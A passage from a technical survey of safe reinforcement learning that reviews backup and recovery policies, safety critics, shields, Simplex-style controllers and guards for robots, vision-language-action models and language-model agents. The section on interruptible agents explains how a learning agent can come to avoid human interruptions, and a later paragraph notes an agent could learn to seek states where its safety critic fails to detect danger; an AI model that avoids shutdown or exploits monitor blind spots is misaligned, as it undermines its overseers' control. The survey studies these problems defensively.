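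The method also raised scores in three Atari games, but the best ψ varied by game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the average score rose from 2,285 to 2,711 at ψ = 0.10. In Q\*bert, it rose from 16,881 to 17,642 at ψ = 0.05 but fell to 298 at ψ = 0.25. Retraining again involves finding the right weight. The method is also of little use for a fixed policy. The penalty changes the actions within each option but leaves the termination rule unchanged, and every option can start in every state. Jain and colleagues suggest restricting the initiation sets as future work.

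### Practising where failure is cheap

Robots often have to learn a new task in a place where failures can do a lot of damage. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) first lets the agent fail where it will do less damage. Its method, SQRL, trains a policy and a safety critic on an easier task, for example in simulation or at low speed. The agent then learns a harder task. The program samples several actions from the task policy, discards those whose risk, as estimated by the critic, is above a limit ε, and picks from the rest. If they are all too risky, it picks the least risky one. SQRL does not use a separate recovery policy.

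The critic has to learn from careful behaviour. If its training data came from a reckless early policy, it would rate even a cautious step as dangerous, because reckless steps usually followed. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on runs in which it was already rejecting actions, so it learned how risky an action is when the agent behaves carefully afterwards.

A simulated four-legged robot with the critic learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then practised at 0.4. It fell in about 5 percent of its attempts at the higher speed, about a third as often as a robot without the critic. On a harder task, turning a cube in a robot hand, SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but an ordinary learner became better at the task because SQRL's critic had become too cautious. The limit ε gives some control over this caution. In a grid-like world with two lava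 pits, an agent with ε = 0.05 walked around both, while one with ε = 0.2 took the narrow bridge between them.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that the agent's risk stays below ε during the new task. The critic must be exact, its training must have covered every state and action that comes up later, and a safe action must always exist. A robot that has to move faster than before is likely to encounter states or take actions that the training did not cover.

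*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), which earlier sections used as a baseline, trains a safety critic and a recovery policy before the task policy starts learning. It trains both on recorded examples of failure, which an engineer can collect by deliberately steering the robot into obstacles. The recovery policy takes control when the critic's estimate of risk is too high.

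Overrides can interfere with the task policy's learning. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward at a wall, and the recovery policy reverses instead. If the program records "reversed, no reward", the task policy learns something about reversing but nothing about the action it proposed, so it may propose that action forever. Recovery RL records the proposed action with the outcome that followed, so the task policy learns that proposing "forward" at that spot moves it backwards. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

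Thananjeyan and colleagues measured successes per violation over all of training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times higher on a physical surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The robot experiment had only three runs per method.

Their other tests are more informative about fixed policies:

- Leaving out the recorded failures made the results much worse, while freezing the critic and recovery policy after the initial training did much less damage. The safety parts can therefore do most of their learning in advance.
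- For a simulated task of pulling a block out from among others, 1,000 recorded steps were about as good as 20,000. The data requirement can be modest.
- In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The switching rule had noticed the danger, but either the handoff came too late or the recovery policy wasn't good enough.

### Whose future risk should the critic predict?

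*RECREG* and Recovery RL use critics that predict different risks. In Recovery RL, the critic predicts the risk if the agent continues with its usual mixture of task and recovery actions. It may therefore reject an action from which the backup could still save the agent, because the task policy would probably take another risk afterwards. The critic in *RECREG* estimates the risk if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action and keeps control, as in the definition of the recoverable set. This leads to fewer unnecessary handoffs.

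Unlike the probabilistic shields described earlier, *RECREG* also limits the total risk. It sets a limit for each step, and the limits add up to no more than the risk allowed for the whole run. With a total of 5 percent and 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.05 percent per step. The safety theorem holds for any task policy, including a fixed one, if the backup is safe enough from every starting state and the program can evaluate its risk correctly. An equal split is usually too cautious, so *RECREG* also tests a version that tracks unused risk.

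The task policy's learning rule also changes, giving any action the shield rejects a value of zero instead of recording what the backup achieved. Relabelling alone can fail early in training, when some unsafe actions get past the critic. If one of them earns a high reward, the task policy may keep proposing it. A value of zero removes this incentive as long as rewards are never negative. If rewards can be negative, a forbidden action could be valued above a permitted one.

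With exact knowledge of the environment, *RECREG* earned more reward than an earlier shield with formal guarantees in all four small tasks where the two were compared. In one task, its average return was 26.3, compared with 19.0 for the earlier shield. In another, 95.1 percent of runs were safe, slightly below the required 96 percent. *RECREG* also outperformed other methods in the Atari game Seaquest, where the agent controls a submarine and one rule required it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The full guarantee doesn't automatically extend to such games, because a learned model has to predict the risk.

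### Training with a guard and deploying without it

Some safety layers are too slow or resource-intensive to keep after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes SAILR, a method that uses a backup policy during training and then removes it. SAILR compares each proposed action with what the backup policy would do, and the backup takes control if the proposed action is too much riskier. The learner treats this as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1, and so learns to avoid interventions.

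They prove two bounds on the policy that results. Let P be the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, and let ε measure how far the learning algorithm is from an optimal solution of its modified task. Then

loss in return ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

added risk compared with the backup policy ≤ ε

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the largest possible return at γ = 0.99 is 100. If the best policy would trigger an intervention in 2 percent of runs, the first bound allows a loss of up to 4 + ε. A backup that intervenes too readily therefore makes the final policy worse, even though the final policy runs without the backup.

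The second bound keeps the added risk below 1 percentage point only if ε is below 0.01, which is one ten-thousandth of the largest return. Learning algorithms for neural networks rarely guarantee such a small ε, so the evidence for safe deployment is mostly experimental. In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues found far fewer unsafe training runs than with standard methods, and the final policies performed well without the backup. A backup that remains in place doesn't depend on the task policy having learned to act safely.

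### A filter in training or only at deployment

The most direct way to measure what a fixed policy loses by not training with a safety filter is to compare it with a policy trained with the filter, deploying both behind that filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports this comparison for the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor drone that had to follow a path without leaving a permitted region.

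At each step, their filter searches for a plan that keeps the drone within its limits, allows for errors in the model, and ends in a region where a simple controller can keep the drone safe. Of these plans, it chooses one that changes the proposed actions least. No second policy takes full control, so there is no handoff in the strict sense.

The policy trained without the filter followed the path poorly once the filter was added. Near the boundary, the filter has to keep correcting such a policy, which can cause the kind of oscillation that Jäger and colleagues describe. The policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path.

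Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to training. The filter corrected unsafe actions, every episode started in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan, and the reward included a penalty for corrections:

reward − α · (size of the correction)²

With α = 1, a correction of 0.1 carries a penalty of 0.01 and a correction of 0.5 carries a penalty of 0.25, so large corrections are penalized much more than small ones. Together, the changes prevented violations during training, sped up learning and improved the final performance with the filter in place. Oh and colleagues saw a similar speed-up in their simulated car, though it was smaller when the car drove to a goal than when it drove in circles.

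The drone comparison probably exaggerates the loss for a typical fixed policy. The policy trained without the filter was also not penalized for leaving the permitted region, so it had no reason to stay away from the boundary. A deployed policy that rarely nears its limits would need fewer corrections and lose less. Conversely, a policy may come to depend on its filter, like the pendulum policy that learned only from its backup's replacements. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept this risk because they intend the filter to stay on.

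### When the wrapped agent keeps learning

So far, the agent has either finished learning or trained with the safety layer in place. Engineers can also add the layer to a trained policy and let the agent keep learning during use. The handoffs can then change what it learns about the task.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching boxes from outside, because fetching is more important. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back in, so it earns nothing. Fetching therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the person only meant to protect it from the rain. Removing the interrupted runs from the training data isn't a simple solution, because this is also likely to bias what the robot learns.

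"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes interruptions that closely resemble options. Each interruption has a function I that determines when it should start, a policy that acts during it, and a number θ that limits how often it actually happens. The aim is for the agent to learn the policy that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

An agent that counts interruptions as part of its task can go wrong by learning to avoid them. For example, an agent in state 1 can take a safe action worth 0.9 and stay there, or take one worth 1 and move to state 2. In state 2 it can earn another 1 and return, but it earns nothing if it is interrupted there. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, going back and forth has a value of 2, compared with 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 for staying in state 1. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the value of moving drops below 1.75, so the agent will stay in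 state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Two classic methods update the value of an action towards slightly different targets:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · (the value of the best next action).
- Sarsa uses r + γ · (the value of the next action that the agent really takes).

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and a safety option forces the agent to brake, which is worth 2. Ignoring the immediate reward, Q-learning's target is 9, the discounted value of the best action, while Sarsa's is 1.8, the discounted value of braking. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions, and that Sarsa may not. Sarsa needs only a small correction, using an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They leave open whether a similar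 correction is possible for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. This gap matters because robot learning relies heavily on such methods.

The proof also requires the agent to ignore some interruptions, since an agent that never acts in a state can't learn about it. One permitted schedule interrupts with probability 1 − c/log t at step t. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7 percent of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c makes this rarer but slows learning in the states that the safety option protects. Even rare exceptions may be unacceptable for a robot at the edge of a cliff.

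Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as if interruptions did not exist, whereas SAILR and the drone filter penalise the agent for causing them. Either approach can be right, depending on the reason for the override. A wall is part of the task, and a robot should learn to stay away from it. Rain in the warehouse is a temporary problem that the designers don't want to influence the robot's choice of work. Penalties also carry a risk if the switching rule is imperfect, because the agent could learn to reduce them either by avoiding danger or by seeking out situations where the safety critic fails to detect it.

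A policy avoids this problem while it remains fixed. Orseau and Armstrong note that engineers can wait until an agent has finished learning before adding interruptions, so that the interruptions don't distort what it learns. The bias can return if the team uses records from the protected robot to train its next version. Those records should therefore include the action the base policy proposed, the action the robot carried out, and which option was in control.

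## Experiments with large pretrained models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. One widely tested example, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.6 billion parameters. Language-model agents act through tools such as web browsers, databases and payment systems. Most people who deploy these models cannot afford to retrain them, and some have no access to the parameters.

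Adding a warning to a large pretrained model's instruction may not change what the model does. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) found that written safety constraints can have little effect on the actions of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. A separate layer around the unchanged model is therefore attractive, but many of the layers researchers have built are not safety options.

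### Correcting a robot's actions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, placed a constraint layer called AEGIS between π0.5 and a simulated robot arm. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, names the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. A detector finds this object in the image, and depth cameras give its position.
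3. A program encloses the obstacle in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another.
4. At each step, the program picks the action closest to π0.5's proposal that doesn't bring the ellipsoids together too fast.

The speed limit is 10 times the remaining distance per second, so a gripper 1 centimetre from the obstacle can approach it at up to 10 centimetres per second. The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2 percent of each control cycle.

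Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the first three steps are accurate. In their tests, 31 percent of episodes still had a collision. They blame misidentified obstacles and poor position estimates. The rest of the arm also has no constraint. Task success rose on average, because the robot stopped knocking obstacles in front of the objects it needed, but it fell from 54 to 46 percent on the longest tasks. Avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to heights that were rare in π0.5's training data, where the model may behave erratically.

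Layers of this type locate the obstacle once, at the start of an episode. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested what happens when obstacles move. A layer with a fixed obstacle position had collisions in 71 percent of episodes, compared with 76 percent for π0.5 alone. Their layer, KNOWS, reads a small part of π0.5's internal activity that indicates which object the robot is reaching for. It treats everything else as an obstacle and updates all positions at every step. With KNOWS, 27 percent of episodes had collisions. The layer takes 49 milliseconds per step, just under the 50-millisecond limit for a robot that acts 20 times a second. Most of that time is spent finding the objects, while reading the model's target takes 0.8 milliseconds.

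AEGIS and KNOWS only resemble a safety option, because π0.5 still proposes every action and no second policy takes over. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) points out that the standard form of this correction constrains only the next state. KNOWS makes an emergency stop when it finds no safe action. That stop is a very simple option, but a stationary arm cannot dodge an obstacle moving towards it.

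### Predicting danger in a learned representation

Some dangers, such as a spill, are hard to describe with ellipsoids. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced filters that work inside a world model. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers (544 in one experiment), and a second network predicts how the list changes after each action. A classifier marks the lists that represent failure. Using only the world model's predictions, the filter then learns a safety policy that avoids those lists and a value V that is negative where failure looks unavoidable.

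Under the switching rule in *AnySafe* (2025), the safety policy acts unless V is positive in the state predicted to follow the proposed action. This qualifies as a safety option and works with any task policy, but it uses the same threshold for leaving the task policy and resuming it.

The recoverable set is now only as good as the world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that both the training and the switching rely on imagined futures. The encoder may also discard something important, and according to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. If the encoder gives a full cup and an empty cup the same numbers, the filter must treat both as full, which is too cautious, or both as empty, which causes spills.

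Tabbara and colleagues let the user state the danger in words, such as "avoid the milk box". Their safety critic uses π0.5's encoder to read the images and the sentence. It estimates how close the robot would come to failure if it carried out the proposed action and the safety policy then took over. If that margin is too small, the system samples actions from the safety policy and from around the proposed action, then uses the safe one closest to the proposal. In these tests, the task controller was a program that ignored the constraint, not a VLA.

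| Layer and test | Collisions, controller alone | With layer | Task success, controller alone | With layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, fixed obstacles | 83% | 31% | 58% | 68% |
| KNOWS, moving obstacles | 76% | 27% | 69% | 69% |
| Language filter, moving a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Language filter, wiping a table | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

The rows cover different tasks and so can't be ranked against each other, but the language filter lost a lot of task success for a modest gain in safety. Poor vision explains only part of this, because even with exact object positions the filter had collisions in 46 percent of the block episodes and completed 60 percent of them.

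To define harm for the critic's training, Tabbara and colleagues used distances from the simulator, because vision-language models were too unreliable. They tested eleven of these models on 500 images, half of which showed a violation such as a toppled object. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56 percent of the violations, and several models labelled almost every image safe. Newer models may do better, but a switching rule with this detection rate would miss nearly half of the violations.

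### Retreating and trying again

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, added a much simpler second policy to three frozen VLAs. A small network reads the VLA's internal features and estimates the probability that the episode will fail. When this estimate exceeds a threshold, the program pauses the VLA, moves the arm back along its recent path, and returns control to the VLA. The network has less than 1 percent as many parameters as the VLA. It learned only from the VLA's successes and failures, so nobody had to demonstrate a recovery.

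The retreat is close to a standard option. It can start when the predicted probability of failure is high, its policy replays the stored movements in reverse, and it stops after a set number of steps or when that probability falls. But even a semi-Markov option cannot depend on events before it started, as the retreat does. The definition applies if the stored movements count as part of the state.

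On a simulated benchmark of long tasks, the success rate rose from 61.0 to 68.4 percent for SmolVLA, from 94.7 to 96.3 percent for π0.5, and from 85.3 to 92.4 percent for π0-FAST. Landeg and Tambe had chosen their settings partly from results on these same random seeds. On new seeds, π0.5 gained only 0.7 percentage points, while the other two models gained about as much as before.

False alarms matter more when the VLA is already good. If a fraction F of episodes would fail and S would succeed, and the layer rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, then success changes by

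cF − bS

On one set of short tasks, π0.5 succeeds 124 times for every failure. Spoiling 1 percent of the successes would outweigh rescuing every failure.

Detectors such as *VLA-FAIL* (2026) and *FailureSpot* (2026) could trigger a retreat like this one, but they have no recovery policy. *ForkCast* (2026) predicts how much progress the robot would make by continuing and by each available repair, then compares the predictions, so it needs no separate detector. Sutton and colleagues similarly compare the value of continuing an option with the value of stopping it.

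A robot that succeeds after a retreat might have succeeded without it. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 three times from each starting scene, and the outcomes differed in 39 to 60 percent of scenes, depending on the task. They therefore compared a learned correction with a plain second attempt. Of the hammering episodes that failed at first, 63.5 percent succeeded with the correction and 43.2 percent with only a second attempt. The correction raised overall success by 13.5 points on this task and had no detectable effect on three others.

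A scripted retreat triggered by a timer raised success on the hammering task by 15.3 points, so the learned correction had no visible advantage over it. Pausing the arm changed success by less than two points. On another task, a scripted retreat made previously successful episodes fail 12.6 points more often than a plain rerun did. Sheng and colleagues warn that a badly timed retreat on a physical robot could cause a collision.

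Both experiments provide good evidence that a frozen VLA can resume work after a handoff. They measured unfinished tasks rather than damage, so they provide little evidence that the handoff makes anyone safer.

### Steering a language-model agent to safety

Most guards for language models only block dangerous outputs. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that a model steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act. Their guard, ReGuard, has a fallback policy as well as a monitor. Both come from one small language model with about a billion parameters, which reads a text description of the situation.

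The training uses a margin ℓ(s), the distance to failure in state s. For a car this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent it is the budget minus the cart total. The safety value is

V = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ(sₜ)]

V, unlike a return, depends only on the worst moment under the best possible policy. If the best possible steering clears an obstacle by half a metre, V is 0.5. If every way of steering ends in a crash, V is negative and the state is outside the recoverable set.

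ReGuard learns to estimate this value for each proposed action, assuming the fallback policy takes over afterwards. If the estimate is positive, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, ReGuard generates a replacement, such as steering left. ReGuard meets the definition of a safety option because it can return control to the agent at the next step.

When ReGuard's policy made every decision in a simulated driving task, it reached the goal in 77 percent of runs and failed in 19 percent. A version given exact positions instead of text reached the goal in 85 percent and failed in 13 percent. Pandya and colleagues also put the same guard around three Llama models without retraining them, and it gave the highest success rate with each. A guard that could only stop had the fewest failures because the simulation ended as soon as it raised an alarm, but it did not increase the number of completed trips.

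Giving the stopping guard a recovery policy hardly helped, because the guard checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. In the wall example, the vehicle would pass that check at distance 10, even though it already has to brake there. ReGuard checks further ahead, but it is overconfident and detected only 56 percent of the cases in which its own fallback would fail.

The other tests are weaker evidence. In a shopping task, ReGuard kept 7 of 8 carts within budget, compared with 5 for the same small model without the safety training and 7 for GPT-4o. In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, and failures fell from 55 to 25 percent. When the driver listened only to urgent advice, failures fell from 68 to 57 percent. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct steering direction, so this test measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver.

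Engineers who use one guard with several models may hope to replace a model without repeating the safety argument, which is possible only under certain conditions. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) finds that a widely used way of certifying such guards violates those conditions.

### A guard that only judges

ReGuard needs a simulator and one fixed definition of harm. But for an office agent, what counts as harm depends on the situation. Deleting a file may be fine in a personal folder and forbidden in a shared one. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to read a record of everything the agent did, choose the relevant sets of written safety rules from a library of 30, and label the record safe or unsafe.

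On 7,369 records from six benchmarks, RePolicy averaged an F1 score of 88.2, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 84.2. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe records found. Because 74 percent of the records are unsafe, a guard that called everything unsafe would still average 79.8. On OpenAgentSafety, one of the six benchmarks, that guard would score 79.1, compared with RePolicy's 62.8. A switching rule must also avoid false alarms, which F1 measures poorly when most records are unsafe.

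RePolicy could trigger a handoff, but it has no safety option to hand over to. It also judges records once they are complete, when any harm has already happened. Jiang and colleagues leave the question of when to interrupt a running agent to future work. Connecting RePolicy to a fallback like ReGuard's would raise another problem, because that fallback learned to avoid only one kind of harm.

### When stopping does damage

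Holding still may not be enough, even for a robot. *ActFovea* (2026) tested a safeguard for vision-language-action models (VLAs) against a camera feed that kept replaying an old image. The safeguard ended all 2,000 episodes safely, after about two small movements. A simpler safeguard held the arm still at 97 percent of its decisions but never ended the episode, leaving it unresolved.

Tool use makes stopping harder still. If a guard stops an agent after it has moved 500 of 1,000 customer records from one database to another, neither database is complete. If a payment request times out, the supplier may not get paid if the agent stops, but may get paid twice if it tries again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not go through, if repeating it has no further effect, or if the receiving system removes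 duplicates.

A useful safety option would therefore finish the operation or undo it. *Planarian* (2026) comes closest. It saves snapshots of local files and programs, and for every change on a remote service it records an action that reverses it, such as cancelling an order. A rollback restores the snapshot and carries out the reversing actions. Adding a switching rule to start the rollback would make it an option that ends at the earlier state. Its recoverable set contains the states in which every remote change has a reversing action that works. A sent email has no reversing action, so the switching rule has to test each proposed action before the agent carries it out.

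*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that deleting a mistake from the agent's conversation doesn't undo a file change or a request to another computer. It also reports that leftover data from an abandoned attempt, stored on the server that runs the model, changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent itself calls the rollback tool when it decides that its approach is no longer worth continuing. The base policy is therefore also the switching rule, so a mistake that the agent doesn't notice never leads to a handoff. An outside guard doesn't rely on the agent to notice mistakes, but its commands have to take effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found gaps in the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of five agent frameworks, which can let an action reach an outside system after someone has tried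 to stop it.

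## Robots and aircraft with a backup controller

Control engineers paired untrusted software with a trusted backup before reinforcement learning researchers used the term "option". Tests on physical machines are more realistic than simulations but less controlled, because engineers cannot risk crashing a fighter jet in repeated trials with and without its safety system.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

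Control engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) for industrial computers whose software had to change without becoming less dependable. The design arose separately from options, which were introduced four years later. Sha later stated the principle in the title of a paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

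Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose a new program sorts lists quickly but may contain errors. The system checks each list the new program produces, and if the list is wrong, BubbleSort, a slow but verified program, sorts it instead. The combined system therefore always gives a correct list. BubbleSort also sets the system's minimum performance, which engineers can raise by verifying a faster program as the backup.

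A computer can discard a badly sorted list and start again, but a vehicle can't take back a movement, so its check has to establish that it will stay in the recoverable set. University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's divide the architecture into three parts, which match the two options and the rule that joins them:

- The complex, high-performance subsystem is the base option. Nobody has to verify it.
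- The simple, high-assurance subsystem is the safety option.
- The safety check and switch logic is the switching rule. It passes control to the simple subsystem at the edge of the recoverable set.

Crenshaw (2008) says the combined system keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of the other. Simplex has no rewards or value functions, so it can't help decide whether a handoff is worth the loss in task performance. The options formalism has both and can help with that decision, but it doesn't require anyone to verify the safety option. *SOTER* and *Neural Simplex Architecture* both build on Simplex, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends it for autonomous systems.

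Most of the robots below have the same three parts as Simplex, but their backups or switching rules are unverified neural networks. They therefore lack Simplex's guarantee, and the evidence that they are safe comes from tests.

### A fast robot that learns when it will crash

In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to run past obstacles to a goal at up to 3.1 metres per second. They then kept this agile policy fixed while they built the safety layer. The policy had already learned some collision avoidance because its reward penalised collisions.

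To learn when the policy fails, He and colleagues ran it through 200,000 simulated episodes and trained a network to estimate

V(s) = max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(s′)}}

Here ζ is positive in a collision and negative elsewhere, l is zero or negative only at the goal, and s′ is the next state under the agile policy. Suppose V is −0.5 at the goal and, one step earlier, l is 0.2 and ζ is −1. Then V at that earlier step is max{−1, min{0.2, −0.5}} = −0.5. The same calculation makes V negative along the whole route to the goal. If the robot hits something on the way, V is positive in the collision and in every state before it. V is therefore zero or negative only where the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision.

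The recovery policy takes over when V is −0.05 or higher, and the agile policy resumes when V falls below that. During recovery, a program searches for forward, sideways and turning speeds that would bring V back below the threshold while moving the robot towards the goal. The recovery policy then tries to reach those speeds as fast as possible. To cover the states in which it would take control, He and colleagues trained it from starting speeds of up to 5.5 metres per second and tilts of up to 30 degrees. The robot may touch the ground with its knees to brake harder.

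Like the earlier critics that predict only the base policy's failures, V doesn't test whether the recovery policy can succeed. Searching for a safe speed helps only if the robot can reach that speed in time, and it may not be able to if it is already too close to an obstacle.

In the simulated tests, He and colleagues placed eight obstacles in a smaller area than in training. They also trained a policy with a constraint on collisions and tested it with and without the recovery layer.

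| Controller | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Constrained policy alone | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Constrained policy with recovery | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

The recovery layer prevented about three quarters of the agile policy's collisions, but the robot reached the goal barely more often. Most of the prevented collisions became runs in which the robot ran out of time. He and colleagues attribute these timeouts to dense obstacles that leave the robot in a dead end. The constrained policy was safer but slower than the agile policy alone. Adding the recovery layer to the constrained policy gave the fewest collisions of all, so an engineer who can retrain a policy may still want a safety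 option.

The exact threshold had little effect on the collision rate, which stayed between 4.3 and 5.8 percent for thresholds between −0.001 and −0.1. The definition of failure in the training data mattered much more. When He and colleagues marked only the moment of collision as a failure, 14.7 percent of the protected runs ended in a collision. Raising ζ gradually over the ten steps before each collision reduced this to 5.7 percent.

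On the physical Go1, the full system succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three sites, two indoors and one outdoors. In a dim corridor, the robot hit an object that its vision network had missed. A recovery policy cannot help if the obstacle is missing from the switching rule's input. Ten runs per site leave a lot of uncertainty, since a robot that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of completing ten runs in a row. He and colleagues trained V with stationary obstacles, and warn that the robot may not escape an obstacle that moves faster than the robot can under the recovery policy.

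### A backup for a robot that is still learning

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a recovery policy to protect a four-legged robot while it learned new ways of walking. They finished the recovery policy first and kept it fixed while the task policy learned.

The trigger is a short list of limits. On the simulated robot, a Unitree Laikago, the recovery policy takes over when the body is lower than 0.40 metres or higher than 0.55, tilts more than about 15 degrees, or moves sideways or rolls too fast. An engineer can read and check these limits much more easily than a neural network.

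Before returning control to the task policy, a program uses a simplified physics model to predict the next w steps under that policy. It returns control only if none of the predicted states would set off the trigger again. The engineer in the earlier vehicle example similarly required room for m base steps.

Yang and colleagues varied w in a simulated task where the robot learned to walk with its feet close together. Increasing w from 0 to 20 steps, or about a third of a second, reduced falls during training from 551 to 204. The program also used the recovery policy more often, up from about 106,000 times to 194,000. Recovery RL, which uses a safety critic to decide when to switch, used its recovery policy about 486,000 times and still had 603 falls.

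On the physical robot, a Unitree A1, Yang and colleagues replaced the learned recovery policy with a model-based controller tuned in simulation, because it worked better. They suggest that a controller with fewer adjustable parameters may be less affected by differences between simulation and reality, which supports Sha's preference for simple backups. The robot also lacked the computing time to look ahead, so they set w to 0 and ran the recovery controller for one second at a time instead. The hardware results are therefore evidence for the trigger and the backup, but not for the look-ahead rule.

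The robot didn't fall during 45 minutes of learning an energy-efficient gait or 29 minutes of learning to walk with its feet close together. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. The first two policies learned from scratch on the robot, so the backup protected it even when the policy was untrained. However, the policy only chose the timing and placement of the steps. A lower-level controller computed the motor torques, which gave even an untrained policy some stability.

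While the robot learned the efficient gait, the recovery controller's share of the steps fell from 20 percent to almost zero. On two legs, that share fell only from 82.5 to 67.5 percent. With a fixed policy, both shares would have stayed near their starting values.

### Falling well and stopping safely

Meng and colleagues built SafeFall, a protective layer for the Unitree G1 that leaves the walking policy fixed and takes over only when a fall is unavoidable. SafeFall's reward function gives contact forces on the head and hands 1,000 times the weight of those on the shins and shoulders. In simulation, the robot learned to pull in its legs so that its lower body hit the ground first, and to rotate its waist by 180 degrees, which no human could do.

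The fall predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average and misclassified 0.06 percent of stable states as falls. Users need to know the false-alarm rate per hour of work, which can't be inferred from the rate per state. The predictor runs 50 times a second, so if its errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds. The rate in ordinary walking should be much lower, because real errors probably cluster in moments when the robot is off balance, and the test data came from walks with deliberate disturbances. The predictor raised no false alarms when the researchers pushed the physical robot gently enough for it to recover.

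SafeFall's best-known results come from simulation, where its protective policy reduced peak contact force by 68.3 percent and peak joint torque by 78.4 percent compared with a walking policy that kept running during the fall. On the physical G1, Meng and colleagues compared SafeFall with damping, a mode in which the motors only resist movement. SafeFall reduced peak impulse (force multiplied by time) by 22.1 percent. In simulation, a similar measure was 18 percent lower than with damping, so the hardware result roughly matches the simulation, but it doesn't confirm the much larger reductions in force and torque. SafeFall works only on flat or nearly flat ground, whereas many of the worst falls happen on stairs and ledges.

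A person may also start a handoff by pressing an emergency stop. On a factory arm, the button can simply cut the power, but a humanoid without power collapses. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, therefore use a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable standing pose. They define

V_stop(s) = the probability that the fallback, started in state s, reaches this pose in time without a fall, a forbidden collision or a violated joint limit

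The states where V_stop is at least α form a recoverable set that allows some risk. To estimate this set, Sun and colleagues take states recorded on a real robot, run the fallback from them in simulation and record whether it succeeds. Most states are easy, so their method concentrates on states where the current estimate is poor. They keep the task policy and the fallback fixed. They deployed the resulting monitor on a physical G1 robot.

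The monitor can also start the stop itself when V_stop falls below α. With α at 0.95, this works well if V_stop declines slowly, because the stop begins while it still has almost a 95 percent chance of success. But a hard push could lower V_stop from 0.99 to 0.3 in a single step. The monitor would then start a stop that would probably fail, even though a controlled fall might do less damage.

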